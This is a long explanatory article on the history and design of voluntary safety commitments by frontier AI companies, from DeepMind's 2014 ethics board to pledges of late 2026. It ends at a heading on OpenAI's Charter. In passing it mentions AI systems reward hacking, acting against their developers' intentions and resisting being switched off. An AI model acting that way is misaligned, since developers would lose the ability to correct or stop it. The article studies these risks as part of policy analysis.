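# Safety commitments by frontier AI companies: where they came from and what they have done for AI safety

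## What counts as a safety commitment by an AI company?

A safety commitment is a public promise by an AI company about what it will or will not do to keep its systems from causing serious harm. Companies have made such promises since at least 2014, when Google agreed to set up an ethics board as part of its purchase of the London laboratory DeepMind. Later ones appear in charters, pledges to governments and long technical policies that state when work on a model must stop. Almost all are voluntary, meaning no law required them when the companies made them. For most of the period since 2014, few laws dealt with the most powerful AI systems, so these promises made up a large part of the rules on how companies built them.

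Self-regulation is an arrangement in which an industry or company sets its own rules and polices them itself. It remains the American approach. When six companies signed new pledges at the White House in September 2026, Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that the country would continue with self-regulation.

Companies also talk about safety without promising anything, in research papers, forecasts and calls for regulation. A commitment binds the company's own future conduct. As a rough test, a statement is a commitment if an outsider could later show that the company had broken it. One borderline case is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated safety goals that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced in February 2026. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation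 GovAI, reports that Anthropic describes these goals as "no hard commitments" while accepting that missing them would "reflect poorly" on the company.

### Frontier AI and the harms at issue

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The frontier moves as stronger models are released, which can determine what a promise covers. Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023) reports that seven companies made pledges to the US government on 21 July 2023. Under the text published in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*, promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than the frontier at the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Those promises therefore did not cover the products that the companies were already selling.

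The best-known frontier developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, and Google, whose DeepMind division makes Gemini. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI have also made safety commitments about advanced models. So have Cohere in Canada, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, also lists Mistral in France and Zhipu AI and Minimax in China as signatories of an international pledge.

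Most of these promises concern a few severe harms. The first is help with weapons, above all biological ones. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon and fewer still want to, so a model that could replace an expert adviser would greatly increase the number of people able to try. The second is cyberattacks, which a model could automate or strengthen. The third is loss of control, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. Many companies also watch for models that can do AI research, because such models could speed up AI development beyond anyone's ability to make it safe. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, December 2025 edition) records that Cohere and Nvidia also cover unlawful discrimination.

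### Five kinds of promise

Some promises are part of a company's legal structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The *Public Benefit Report* (Anthropic, 2026) gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can choose members of Anthropic's board.

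Statements of principle are a looser kind of commitment. In December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others signed the Dumfries House Principles, which a British foundation drafted after King Charles III invited the companies to a meeting in Scotland. The signatories promise models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", but it is hard to think of a test result that would prove a breach. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, found it unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

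In a joint pledge, several companies make the same promises to a government. For example, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026. They promised to set up internal safety teams, technical controls, outside audits and review by a board committee. The accord's full title refers to "super intelligence", but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that this is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

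A safety framework is a company's published policy for finding and limiting severe risks from its models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 under the name responsible scaling policy (RSP), and for a time people used that name for all such documents. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), tiers of required protection with higher numbers for greater danger. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with a framework.

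Finally, companies promise money, computing power, or access for outsiders. The older form of access is pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders examine a model before its release. Embedded evaluators get more access to the company, and it is lasting, like an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company committed to embedded evaluators on its own initiative and has begun working with them.

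A promise can be of more than one kind. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies jointly pledged to write safety frameworks, and each framework then became a separate promise.

### Taking a promise apart

The central device in most safety frameworks is the if-then commitment, a promise of the form "if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place before we go on". Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). One advantage he sees is that people can support such a promise while disagreeing about how soon dangerous models will arrive. People who expect them soon get safeguards soon, and people who doubt they will ever come give up little beyond the cost of testing.

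Suppose that an imaginary company, Larkfield, publishes the following:

> If our tests show that a model could guide a science graduate through making a biological weapon, we will not release it until outside testers have tried and failed to get such guidance from it. If we cannot secure the model against theft, we will also stop training it. We will publish our test results on the day of release. Our safety officer will decide whether we have met these conditions, and our board may amend this policy.

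Seven questions bring out what Larkfield has and has not promised. They work equally well on real commitments.

1. Who promises? Larkfield alone. The wording leaves open whether a buyer of the company would owe anything. This is a live issue: accounts of the September 2026 accord list either xAI or SpaceX, its parent company, as the signatory.

2. To whom? To the public at large, so nobody in particular can complain of a breach. A government that receives a pledge can at least ask for an account of it, and a customer who has the promise in a contract can sue.

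3. What triggers it? A capability threshold, which is the level of a dangerous ability at which a framework demands stronger safeguards. Larkfield's is too loose to test. Karnofsky suggests tightening such a threshold by specifying the person (a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, no deep expertise) and the chance of success, for instance above 10 per cent. The ideal experiment would give the model to one group and only textbooks and search engines to another, then compare how many people built the weapon. Since nobody can run that, testers use harmless stand-ins in a laboratory or, far more often, written questions. A poor score suggests that the model is below the threshold, provided the testers drew out its full ability; a good score does not show that it is above. The point of comparison matters as well. OpenAI, in wording that METR quotes, measures help with known biological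 threats against the tools available in 2021. Other companies may look at marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what other available models already create, and a trigger of that sort recedes whenever a rival releases something stronger.

4. What must then happen? Larkfield must pass an outside round of red-teaming, which means deliberate attempts to make a model behave dangerously, so as to find its weaknesses. It must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who has them can undo its training to refuse harmful requests. If the safeguards are not ready, Larkfield must hold back the release or stop training, and a promise to do so is a pause commitment. METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. Some of these conditions leave room for manoeuvre: in its 2024 framework,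 Google DeepMind kept the option of adding further protocols instead of pausing.

5. What evidence does the company owe? Only test results, with no account of how Larkfield reasoned from them. Companies usually publish such results in a system card (some say "model card"), a document that accompanies a model and reports its tests, abilities and limits. A risk report goes further. It is a periodic document in which a company assesses the overall risk from its models and explains its decision to proceed. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, the section on models that might act against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings rests on eight numbered claims, which gives critics something definite to attack.

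6. Who judges? Larkfield's own safety officer. Real frameworks often add the board or an outside reviewer, though sometimes only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund concluded that under the February 2026 version of its policy Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". An outside party would check each year whether the company had followed its procedures, but would review a risk report only if the model was exceptionally capable and the report heavily redacted. Anthropic has since changed its review rules.

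7. Who may change the text? Larkfield's board, at any time and without notice. Frequent revision is normal: the version list that Anthropic (2023) maintains for its policy runs from 3.0 in February 2026 to 3.4 in early July. It includes the superseded texts, and outsiders can use them to see what moved. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) does the same for retired goals, with their original wording and target dates. A company can also provide for a change in advance through an escape clause, which frees it from the promise if a rival without similar safeguards is about to overtake it.

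Many commitments leave several of these questions open. Tech Policy Press's *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* welcomed the 2023 White House pledges but found them vague or incomplete on accountability, enforcement and timelines.

### What "voluntary" means

Breaking a voluntary commitment carries no penalty in itself. President Trump called the September 2026 accord "morally binding", but Duball noted that the White House had announced no means of enforcing it. In December the six signatories accepted deadlines, including 31 December 2026 for hiring an external auditor. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety in November, which the French safety group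 CeSIA said also lacked strong enforcement, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

A company that breaks such a promise can still suffer for it, most obviously in its reputation. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's former pause commitment made it riskier for the company to release a model without adequate safeguards, because doing so would have drawn public scrutiny and possibly regulators. Staff and customers can add to the pressure. Amodei says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic, and that "almost without fail" those companies then took more interest in it. This is the mechanism behind the race to the top, the idea that one company's good safety practice pushes its rivals to match it. The evidence here is a chief executive's recollection about his own company, so it shows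 that the mechanism can work but gives little indication of how strong it is.

A company's promise can acquire legal force later. A customer may write it into a contract. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and this power may cover public claims about safety. Legislators can go further and make a safety framework compulsory. A California statute, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one. Even so, a company can keep its promises separate from its legal duties. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for its statutory obligations and still describes its responsible scaling policy as "a voluntary framework".

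Karnofsky urged companies to adopt if-then commitments, but he warned that in the long run nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

### Main commitments, 2014 to December 2026

| Date | Who | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Google | Ethics board, as part of the purchase of DeepMind |
| December 2015 | OpenAI | Founding as a non-profit for the benefit of humanity |
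| September 2016 | Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM, Microsoft | Partnership on AI |
| April 2018 | OpenAI | OpenAI Charter |
| June 2018 | Google | AI Principles |
| March 2019 | OpenAI | Capped-profit company under non-profit control |
| 2021 | Anthropic | Founding as a public benefit corporation |
| July 2023 | OpenAI | One fifth of its computing power to date for research on controlling superhuman AI |
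| July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | White House voluntary commitments |
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy |
| November 2023 | Companies at the Bletchley Park summit | Government testing of models before release |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (beta) |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul |
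| August 2024 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute |
| February 2025 | Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI (draft) | First safety frameworks |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a non-profit foundation |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0 |
| Autumn 2026 | Anthropic | Embedded evaluators |
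| September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | White House Accord on Super Intelligence |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI | Paris Call for AI Safety |
| December 2026 | The six signatories of the White House accord | Deadlines for audits, safety teams and controls |
| December 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others | Dumfries House Principles |

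## Which communities first asked AI developers to make safety promises?

The earliest requests came from a small network of philosophers, programmers and donors who thought that machines more intelligent than people might escape human control. The network formed on internet mailing lists around 2000 and gained an academic base at Oxford in 2005. By 2017 its members had invested in DeepMind, one of its main funders had a seat on OpenAI's board, and thousands of people had signed a statement asking developers not to cut corners on safety. Another community, concerned with biased systems and corporate power, formed in the mid-2010s and sought regulation and outside oversight more than promises.

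### The early AI risk community

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, at first tried to bring about superhuman AI. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that he published "The Plan to Singularity" in January 2000 and posted it to several mailing lists, including one for Extropians, who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. SL4, a mailing list on superintelligent AI and existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential), opened in February, and the Singularity Institute was founded in July. The institute's early work was mostly designs for superhuman AI. In those years Yudkowsky also came to see that such a machine would not necessarily follow human morality. The institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, then began working on how to make AI that would.

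For a long time, MIRI intended to solve that problem by building the decisive AI system itself. One commenter under *What just happened*, a retrospective on the web forum LessWrong, recalls a plan to do so with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher. An organisation that expects to build that system has little need for other developers' promises until someone else is likely to build it first.

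LessWrong grew out of a group blog that began in 2006 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). *The Singularity Wars*, a participant's account, describes the forum and its study of clear thinking as partly a tactic for recruiting committed researchers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded FHI in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future. In 2009 he started a book on existential risk, but the chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*, which became a bestseller in 2014. Sandberg (2024) tells this history as an insider in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* and concedes that the account is not unbiased. FHI's researchers gave the community two of its central ideas. One is that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, including harmful ones. The other is that very different goals would give a machine similar reasons to behave dangerously,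 for instance by acquiring resources or resisting being switched off.

Effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, also took shape in Oxford, around the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. It adopted FHI's concern with existential risk and brought in donors. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to the movement, gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. FHI's original backer, the Oxford Martin School, had given £1.3 million over its first six years of funding.

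### Ties to the laboratories

These people knew the founders of the leading laboratories personally. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that DeepMind's three founders all had a connection to Yudkowsky, who introduced one of them, Demis Hassabis, to the investor Peter Thiel. In 2010 Thiel and his firm agreed to invest £1.4 million in DeepMind, the company's first major investment. Another founder, Shane Legg, had won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute for his doctoral work, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Shane Legg*. Hassabis spoke at FHI's first conference on AI in January 2011, where an early manuscript of *Superintelligence* circulated.

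Fear of advanced AI also led some of the people most worried about it to invest in DeepMind. Elon Musk once told Hassabis that he wanted to colonise Mars to escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work only if superintelligent machines did not follow, and Musk soon invested. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also helped to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, joined later funding rounds. In a correction to a post titled *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he put his fund's final stake at about 1 per cent. In return, these investors got a hearing for their concerns, and DeepMind's founders themselves insisted on the ethics board when they sold the company to Google.

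Open Philanthropy went further with OpenAI, recommending a grant of $30 million over three years in March 2017. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board to oversee safety and governance work with one other member. *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains why. Open Philanthropy saw only OpenAI and DeepMind as clearly meeting its criteria of aiming openly at transformative AI, advancing the state of the art and employing top researchers. It thought that if such AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than any group that only studied the risks. It also thought that a partner on the inside could make safety research more respectable and encourage more of it. The two organisations had differed over how widely to distribute AI, since Open Philanthropy thought that some breakthroughs might need to stay secret.

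The published case for the grant mentions no safety conditions that OpenAI had to meet. Open Philanthropy was paying for a relationship that would give it influence, and it disclosed how close the two organizations already were. The OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Hoffman (2017) objected in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that OpenAI was getting something more valuable than money, an endorsement as a safety project. By Hoffman's count, the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI an eighth as much that October, $3.75 million over three years.

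Sociologists have since studied how such a small network became influential. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) calls it an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The paper traces the community's growth through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argues that members who moved into industry, universities and policy organisations brought the community's ideas with them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which draws on that paper, warns that relying heavily on trust and reputation can produce a monoculture. The community's close ties also help explain why it approached developers privately, as investors and board members, before it tried to have them regulated.

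### Why a race pointed to promises

These groups shared an argument about incentives. If several developers are competing to build a transformative system and safety precautions take time, a developer that slows down alone may lose to a less careful one, and the world then gets the less careful system. Even a developer that would prefer to be cautious therefore has reason to cut corners, and so do its rivals.

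Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman turned this into a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*, which FHI researchers were circulating well before a journal published it in 2016. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its *s* is the probability that its system causes no disaster. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who succeeds, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than disaster. If two teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's level of safety equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of a safe outcome is 40 per cent, and it falls to zero if the teams are equally capable and there is any enmity between them.

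In the model, teams that know how capable their rivals are also take greater risks than teams that do not, so openness about capabilities can make a race worse. A promise about safeguards addresses the problem more directly, because rivals who keep to a common minimum cannot get ahead by dropping below it, but the promise must be mutual and each side must believe the other. The model probably overstates the danger where customers will pay more for a reliable product, because in it every precaution causes delay and only one team can win.

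A law could have set that common minimum, but none was likely soon. Sandberg recalls that many of FHI's topics once drew "sneers of derision". After the 2017 meeting at Asilomar, Gizmodo noted that no formal safety regulations or standards bound AI research. Developers, by contrast, were few and approachable, and they depended on scarce staff. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) argues that a shared culture and the shortage of AI talent gave researchers unusual bargaining power. He quotes Hassabis advising them to "vote with their feet" if they disliked what a company was doing. He also argues that experts have the most influence while an issue is new and the terms of debate are still open.

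### Puerto Rico and Asilomar

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014 by the physicist Max Tegmark, Tallinn and others, brought the argument to the wider profession. Its conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 produced an open letter calling for research to make AI safe and beneficial, with a list of research topics. More than 8,000 people eventually signed it. Musk then gave FLI $10 million for such research, and that summer FLI awarded about $7 million to 37 projects. FHI's researchers received $1.8 million. The letter did not address how companies should behave, so no developer could be said to have broken it.

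Over the next two years the subject became more technical. Amodei writes that he was working on AI's risks by 2016, when he and colleagues at several institutions published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper restated some of the philosophers' worries as problems that engineers could study in existing systems, such as reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted.

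FLI held its second large meeting in January 2017 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The Icelandic research institute IIIM counted 150 participants, including Musk, Hassabis and Eric Schmidt, chairman of Google's parent company. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom, who had recently co-written work on race dynamics, spoke there about AI control and governance.

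Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the Asilomar meeting produced its 23 principles. The organisers collected opinions from existing reports on AI, condensed them into a draft list and revised it after surveying the participants. At the meeting, small groups discussed the principles, added new ones and sometimes wrote competing versions. The organisers then polled everyone on each version and kept only principles that at least 90 per cent supported. This threshold gave the list authority but favoured wording that almost nobody there could object to.

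The fifth principle, headed "Race Avoidance", reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." It does not specify which standards apply, how teams should cooperate, or who would judge whether they had done so. OpenAI's Charter addressed the same concern a year later in more specific terms.

According to the encyclopaedia entry *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people eventually signed the principles. The signatories included Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and Anthony Romero, head of the American Civil Liberties Union. People signed as individuals, so Hassabis's signature, for example, did not commit Google.

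Some people also signed with reservations. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, accepted the principle against assuming upper limits on future AI but worried that it implied an imminent danger. He called that idea a "distraction" from nearer problems such as job losses and terrorists' use of AI. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville argued, by contrast, that people working on AI safety should plan for the worst case, as cryptographers do, since little is lost if they turn out to be wrong.

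### The 1975 model

The venue was associated with a famous case of scientists restricting their own research. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues publicly asked researchers to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the products might cause disease. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar and agreed that most of the work could resume under containment matched to the estimated danger, while the riskiest experiments remained off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded.

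This precedent appealed to people worried about AI because experts had acted before any disaster or law, and their rules had then gained official force. But the circumstances were very different. The biologists had already paused when they met, whereas no AI developer had stopped anything by 2017. Most of the biologists worked on public money, which an agency could withhold from anyone who ignored the rules. The leading AI developers were companies or had wealthy private backers, and commercial products were already at stake. The biologists could also specify precautions, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. In 2017 nobody could name an equivalent safeguard for a superhuman machine.

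The biologists had also kept their agenda narrow by leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering genes. People who wanted AI developers to behave better would soon split over a similar complaint about narrowness.

### AI ethics and the Partnership on AI

A separate community had begun with harms from systems already in use. For example, software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend may wrongly mark black defendants as dangerous more often than white ones. The group Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning dates from 2014, the Algorithmic Justice League from 2016 and the AI Now Institute from 2017. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace the roots of AI ethics research to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. They explain that safety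 researchers tend to see the problem as a machine pursuing a badly specified goal, while ethics researchers see it as institutions reproducing old inequalities through software. Ethics researchers' remedies include a say in design for affected people, legal responsibility for harm and strong regulators.

Corporate power is a central concern of this community, which is why it is suspicious of voluntary promises. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), the researchers Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf argue that a small group of industrialists appears to limit what mainstream computer science can say about the industry. If they are right, a company that writes its own promises also has some control over the experts who would judge those promises.

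The industry responded mainly through the Partnership on AI, which Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft set up in September 2016. By early 2020 it had more than 90 members, including civil society groups as well as companies. It worked on recommendations for good practice but could not compel its members to follow them. Belfield considered it an especially notable result of the profession's activism. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in October 2020, saying that it had not seen the Partnership change the attitudes of member companies.

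### What the two communities disputed

Critics from AI ethics argued that attention to speculative catastrophes takes money, talent and political interest away from people whom AI is already harming, many of them in marginalised groups. Roytburg and Miller call the result "deferred justice". Discussing the dangers of future machines also suits companies, because it makes their technology look powerful without criticising their present products. Safety researchers replied that a catastrophe might be irreversible, so waiting for clear evidence could mean acting too late. Some added that calls for justice or inclusion were hard to turn into instructions for engineers.

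One disagreement was about how far off the danger was, and on this the safety side has the stronger case. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that AI was surpassing people "in domain after domain". Faster progress does not settle the separate question of whether concern about catastrophe crowds out concern about bias.

Other criticism concerned who was speaking. Gleiberman, in *Effective Altruism*, calls the movement a "Trojan horse for transhumanism", the project of using technology to transcend human limits. The mailing lists of 2000 are evidence of a shared origin, but not that later members were hiding their aims, and the soundness of the argument about races doesn't depend on who makes it. The charge of insularity is more serious. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports scholars' complaint that ties to effective altruism and related movements shut out other voices, and adds that AI safety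 has since widened its scope. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by working outside universities, researchers avoided academia's problems but may also have lost some of its strengths.

The two fields have mostly worked separately. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. But 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both, so the fields are less separate than they look from collaborations alone.

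Open hostility between AI safety and AI ethics is rare in the research literature. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to classify more than 3,500 papers by how they dealt with the other field. Only 32 were openly confrontational, while 59 tried to connect the two fields' problems. Another 95.4 per cent were classed as "disengagement", though this includes any technical paper that had no occasion to mention the other field. The paper also found concerns common to both fields, including a lack of transparency and inadequate governance.

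## What did AI companies promise before 2023, and what became of it?

Before 2023, AI companies promised ethics boards, limits on military work, caution in publishing, and corporate structures that would put a mission ahead of profit. Few of these promises survive in their original form. Google removed its pledge on weapons, OpenAI left its most striking commitment out of its current principles, and DeepMind never told the public who sat on its ethics board. The promises that companies built into their legal structures have lasted better, though OpenAI's twice nearly failed.

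### DeepMind's ethics board

DeepMind's founders spent much of 2013 negotiating the company's sale to Google. Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google* (2019) that the two sides signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. It gave an ethics board control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could do intellectual tasks at least as well as people, that DeepMind built. Google could not take over such a system alone. Hodson's source for the agreement was an unnamed person familiar with the deal, and another source told him that all three founders sat on the board. The founders also won a ban on military use. Turner, in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, quotes Hassabis as saying that under the sale agreement "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes".

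Outsiders could not check any of this. They learned of the board only through a leak, and three years after the sale DeepMind still refused to say who its members were or whether they had met, according to a Guardian article on the Oxford Martin School's website.

The agreement also had little effect on the products DeepMind was already making. In 2016 co-founder Mustafa Suleyman set up a health division to build Streams, an app that would warn doctors when a patient's condition worsened. He wrote that patient data would never "be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". In November 2018 Google absorbed the division, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. DeepMind told Hodson that no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent and that Google could not use the data for other products. DeepMind may therefore have kept the promise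 about data, although the division did not stay separate from Google.

DeepMind's managers spent years seeking more independence for the whole laboratory. Google ended those talks in 2021, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy*. A council "staffed mostly by senior Google executives" then took over ethical review of DeepMind's work, The Verge reported. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Hassabis had given up the title of DeepMind's chief executive for a wider role in science and long-term strategy. Three engineers told the magazine that the laboratory was losing some of its independence.

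By then Hassabis had changed his mind about what would keep AI safe. He told his biographer that he had first wanted "trustless" arrangements, which would work even if the parties did not trust each other. Later he focused on building trust with Google's leaders, so that he would be "at the table" when a safety question came up.

### Google's AI Principles

Staff protests over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, led Google to adopt its own AI principles. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition against the work, and dozens resigned the following month (Kelleher 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). Google said it would not renew the contract. Days later, on 7 June, it published seven principles and a list of "AI applications we will not pursue".

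The list covered weapons and anything else whose principal purpose or use is to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also covered surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" and any technology whose purpose broke widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google described the principles as "concrete standards" that would govern its research and products, but it kept the right to work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, did not explain how anyone would hold the company to the principles.

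Google announced an advisory council of eight outsiders on 26 March 2019 and dissolved it on 4 April. In between, more than 2,000 employees demanded the removal of one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member resigned.

The list of forbidden applications lasted until 4 February 2025, when Google replaced the principles with three broad aims. Google argued in *Responsible AI* that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, and that governments and standards bodies now published common frameworks. It also described a global competition for AI leadership, which it thought democracies should win, with companies helping to support national security. This last argument is the most serious, since a company that refuses all weapons work leaves its own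 country's defence to others. The argument about common frameworks is weaker, because Google named the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and the American standards institute NIST, and none of their AI frameworks bans weapons work.

Under the new text, Google weighs case by case whether benefits "substantially outweigh" risks. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called the new text's reference to human rights "almost meaningless". Outsiders can also no longer point to a forbidden application and show that Google is working on it. Turner recalls Hassabis, who co-wrote the announcement, saying in a later interview that "nothing's changed about our principles".

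On 27 April 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked CEO Sundar Pichai to refuse a classified contract with the Pentagon, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The next day, Google confirmed that it had signed. The contract lets the Pentagon use Google's Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose", The Next Web reported. It rules out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight, but IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* adds that Google cannot "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. Google therefore has no clear means of enforcing the contract's limits.

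The 2018 principles might even have allowed the deal, since Gemini is a general-purpose model whose principal purpose is not to injure people. The deal is much harder to reconcile with the 2014 promise, which ruled out all military use of DeepMind's technology. Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, had sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal with stricter contract terms. Turner left in June 2026. He concedes that Hassabis's presence may have averted something worse, but argues that it should have produced at least one binding safeguard. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, resigned in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel, as Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*.

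### Ethics washing

By 2019 critics were calling much of this "ethics washing", meaning the use of boards, principles and talk of responsibility to look trustworthy, and perhaps to hold off regulation, while the business carries on as before. Rumman Chowdhury, then head of responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture, told The Verge that Google's council "cannot make changes, it can just make suggestions", and that its members could not discuss them with the public. Mike Bracken, who sat on the panel of outsiders that Suleyman had appointed to review DeepMind Health, had already resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than to oversight. According to Hodson's sources, Suleyman had scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of a non-executive director. DeepMind said it had no recollection of the incident.

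The best reply is that advisers without formal power have sometimes changed what a company did, even when it cost money. Microsoft said it had given up "significant sales" on the recommendation of its ethics committee, Aether. In February 2026, a year after dropping its pledge on weapons, Google withdrew from a $100 million drone-swarm contest following an internal ethics review. Julian Huppert, who chaired the DeepMind Health panel, argued that the panel offered "more radical governance" than Bracken recognised, because its members had no duty of confidentiality and could speak openly, which directors usually cannot do.

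*A New model for oversight of technology companies*, an insider's retrospective from the University of Cambridge, calls the panel "a mixed bag". The panel led to real improvements at DeepMind Health but did not persuade the public that the company was trustworthy, partly because journalists were used to sanitised reports and took its frank criticisms as hints of something much worse. If that is right, ethics washing by some companies makes honest review less rewarding for other companies.

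These cases show that ethics bodies sometimes matter. Outsiders can't tell how often, because a company can publicise the advice it took and keep quiet about the advice it rejected. A body's influence also depends on its design. Google's council, for example, could only advise. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier) sets out the main design choices, including a board's legal structure, who sits on it and whether its decisions bind the company.

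### OpenAI's Charter

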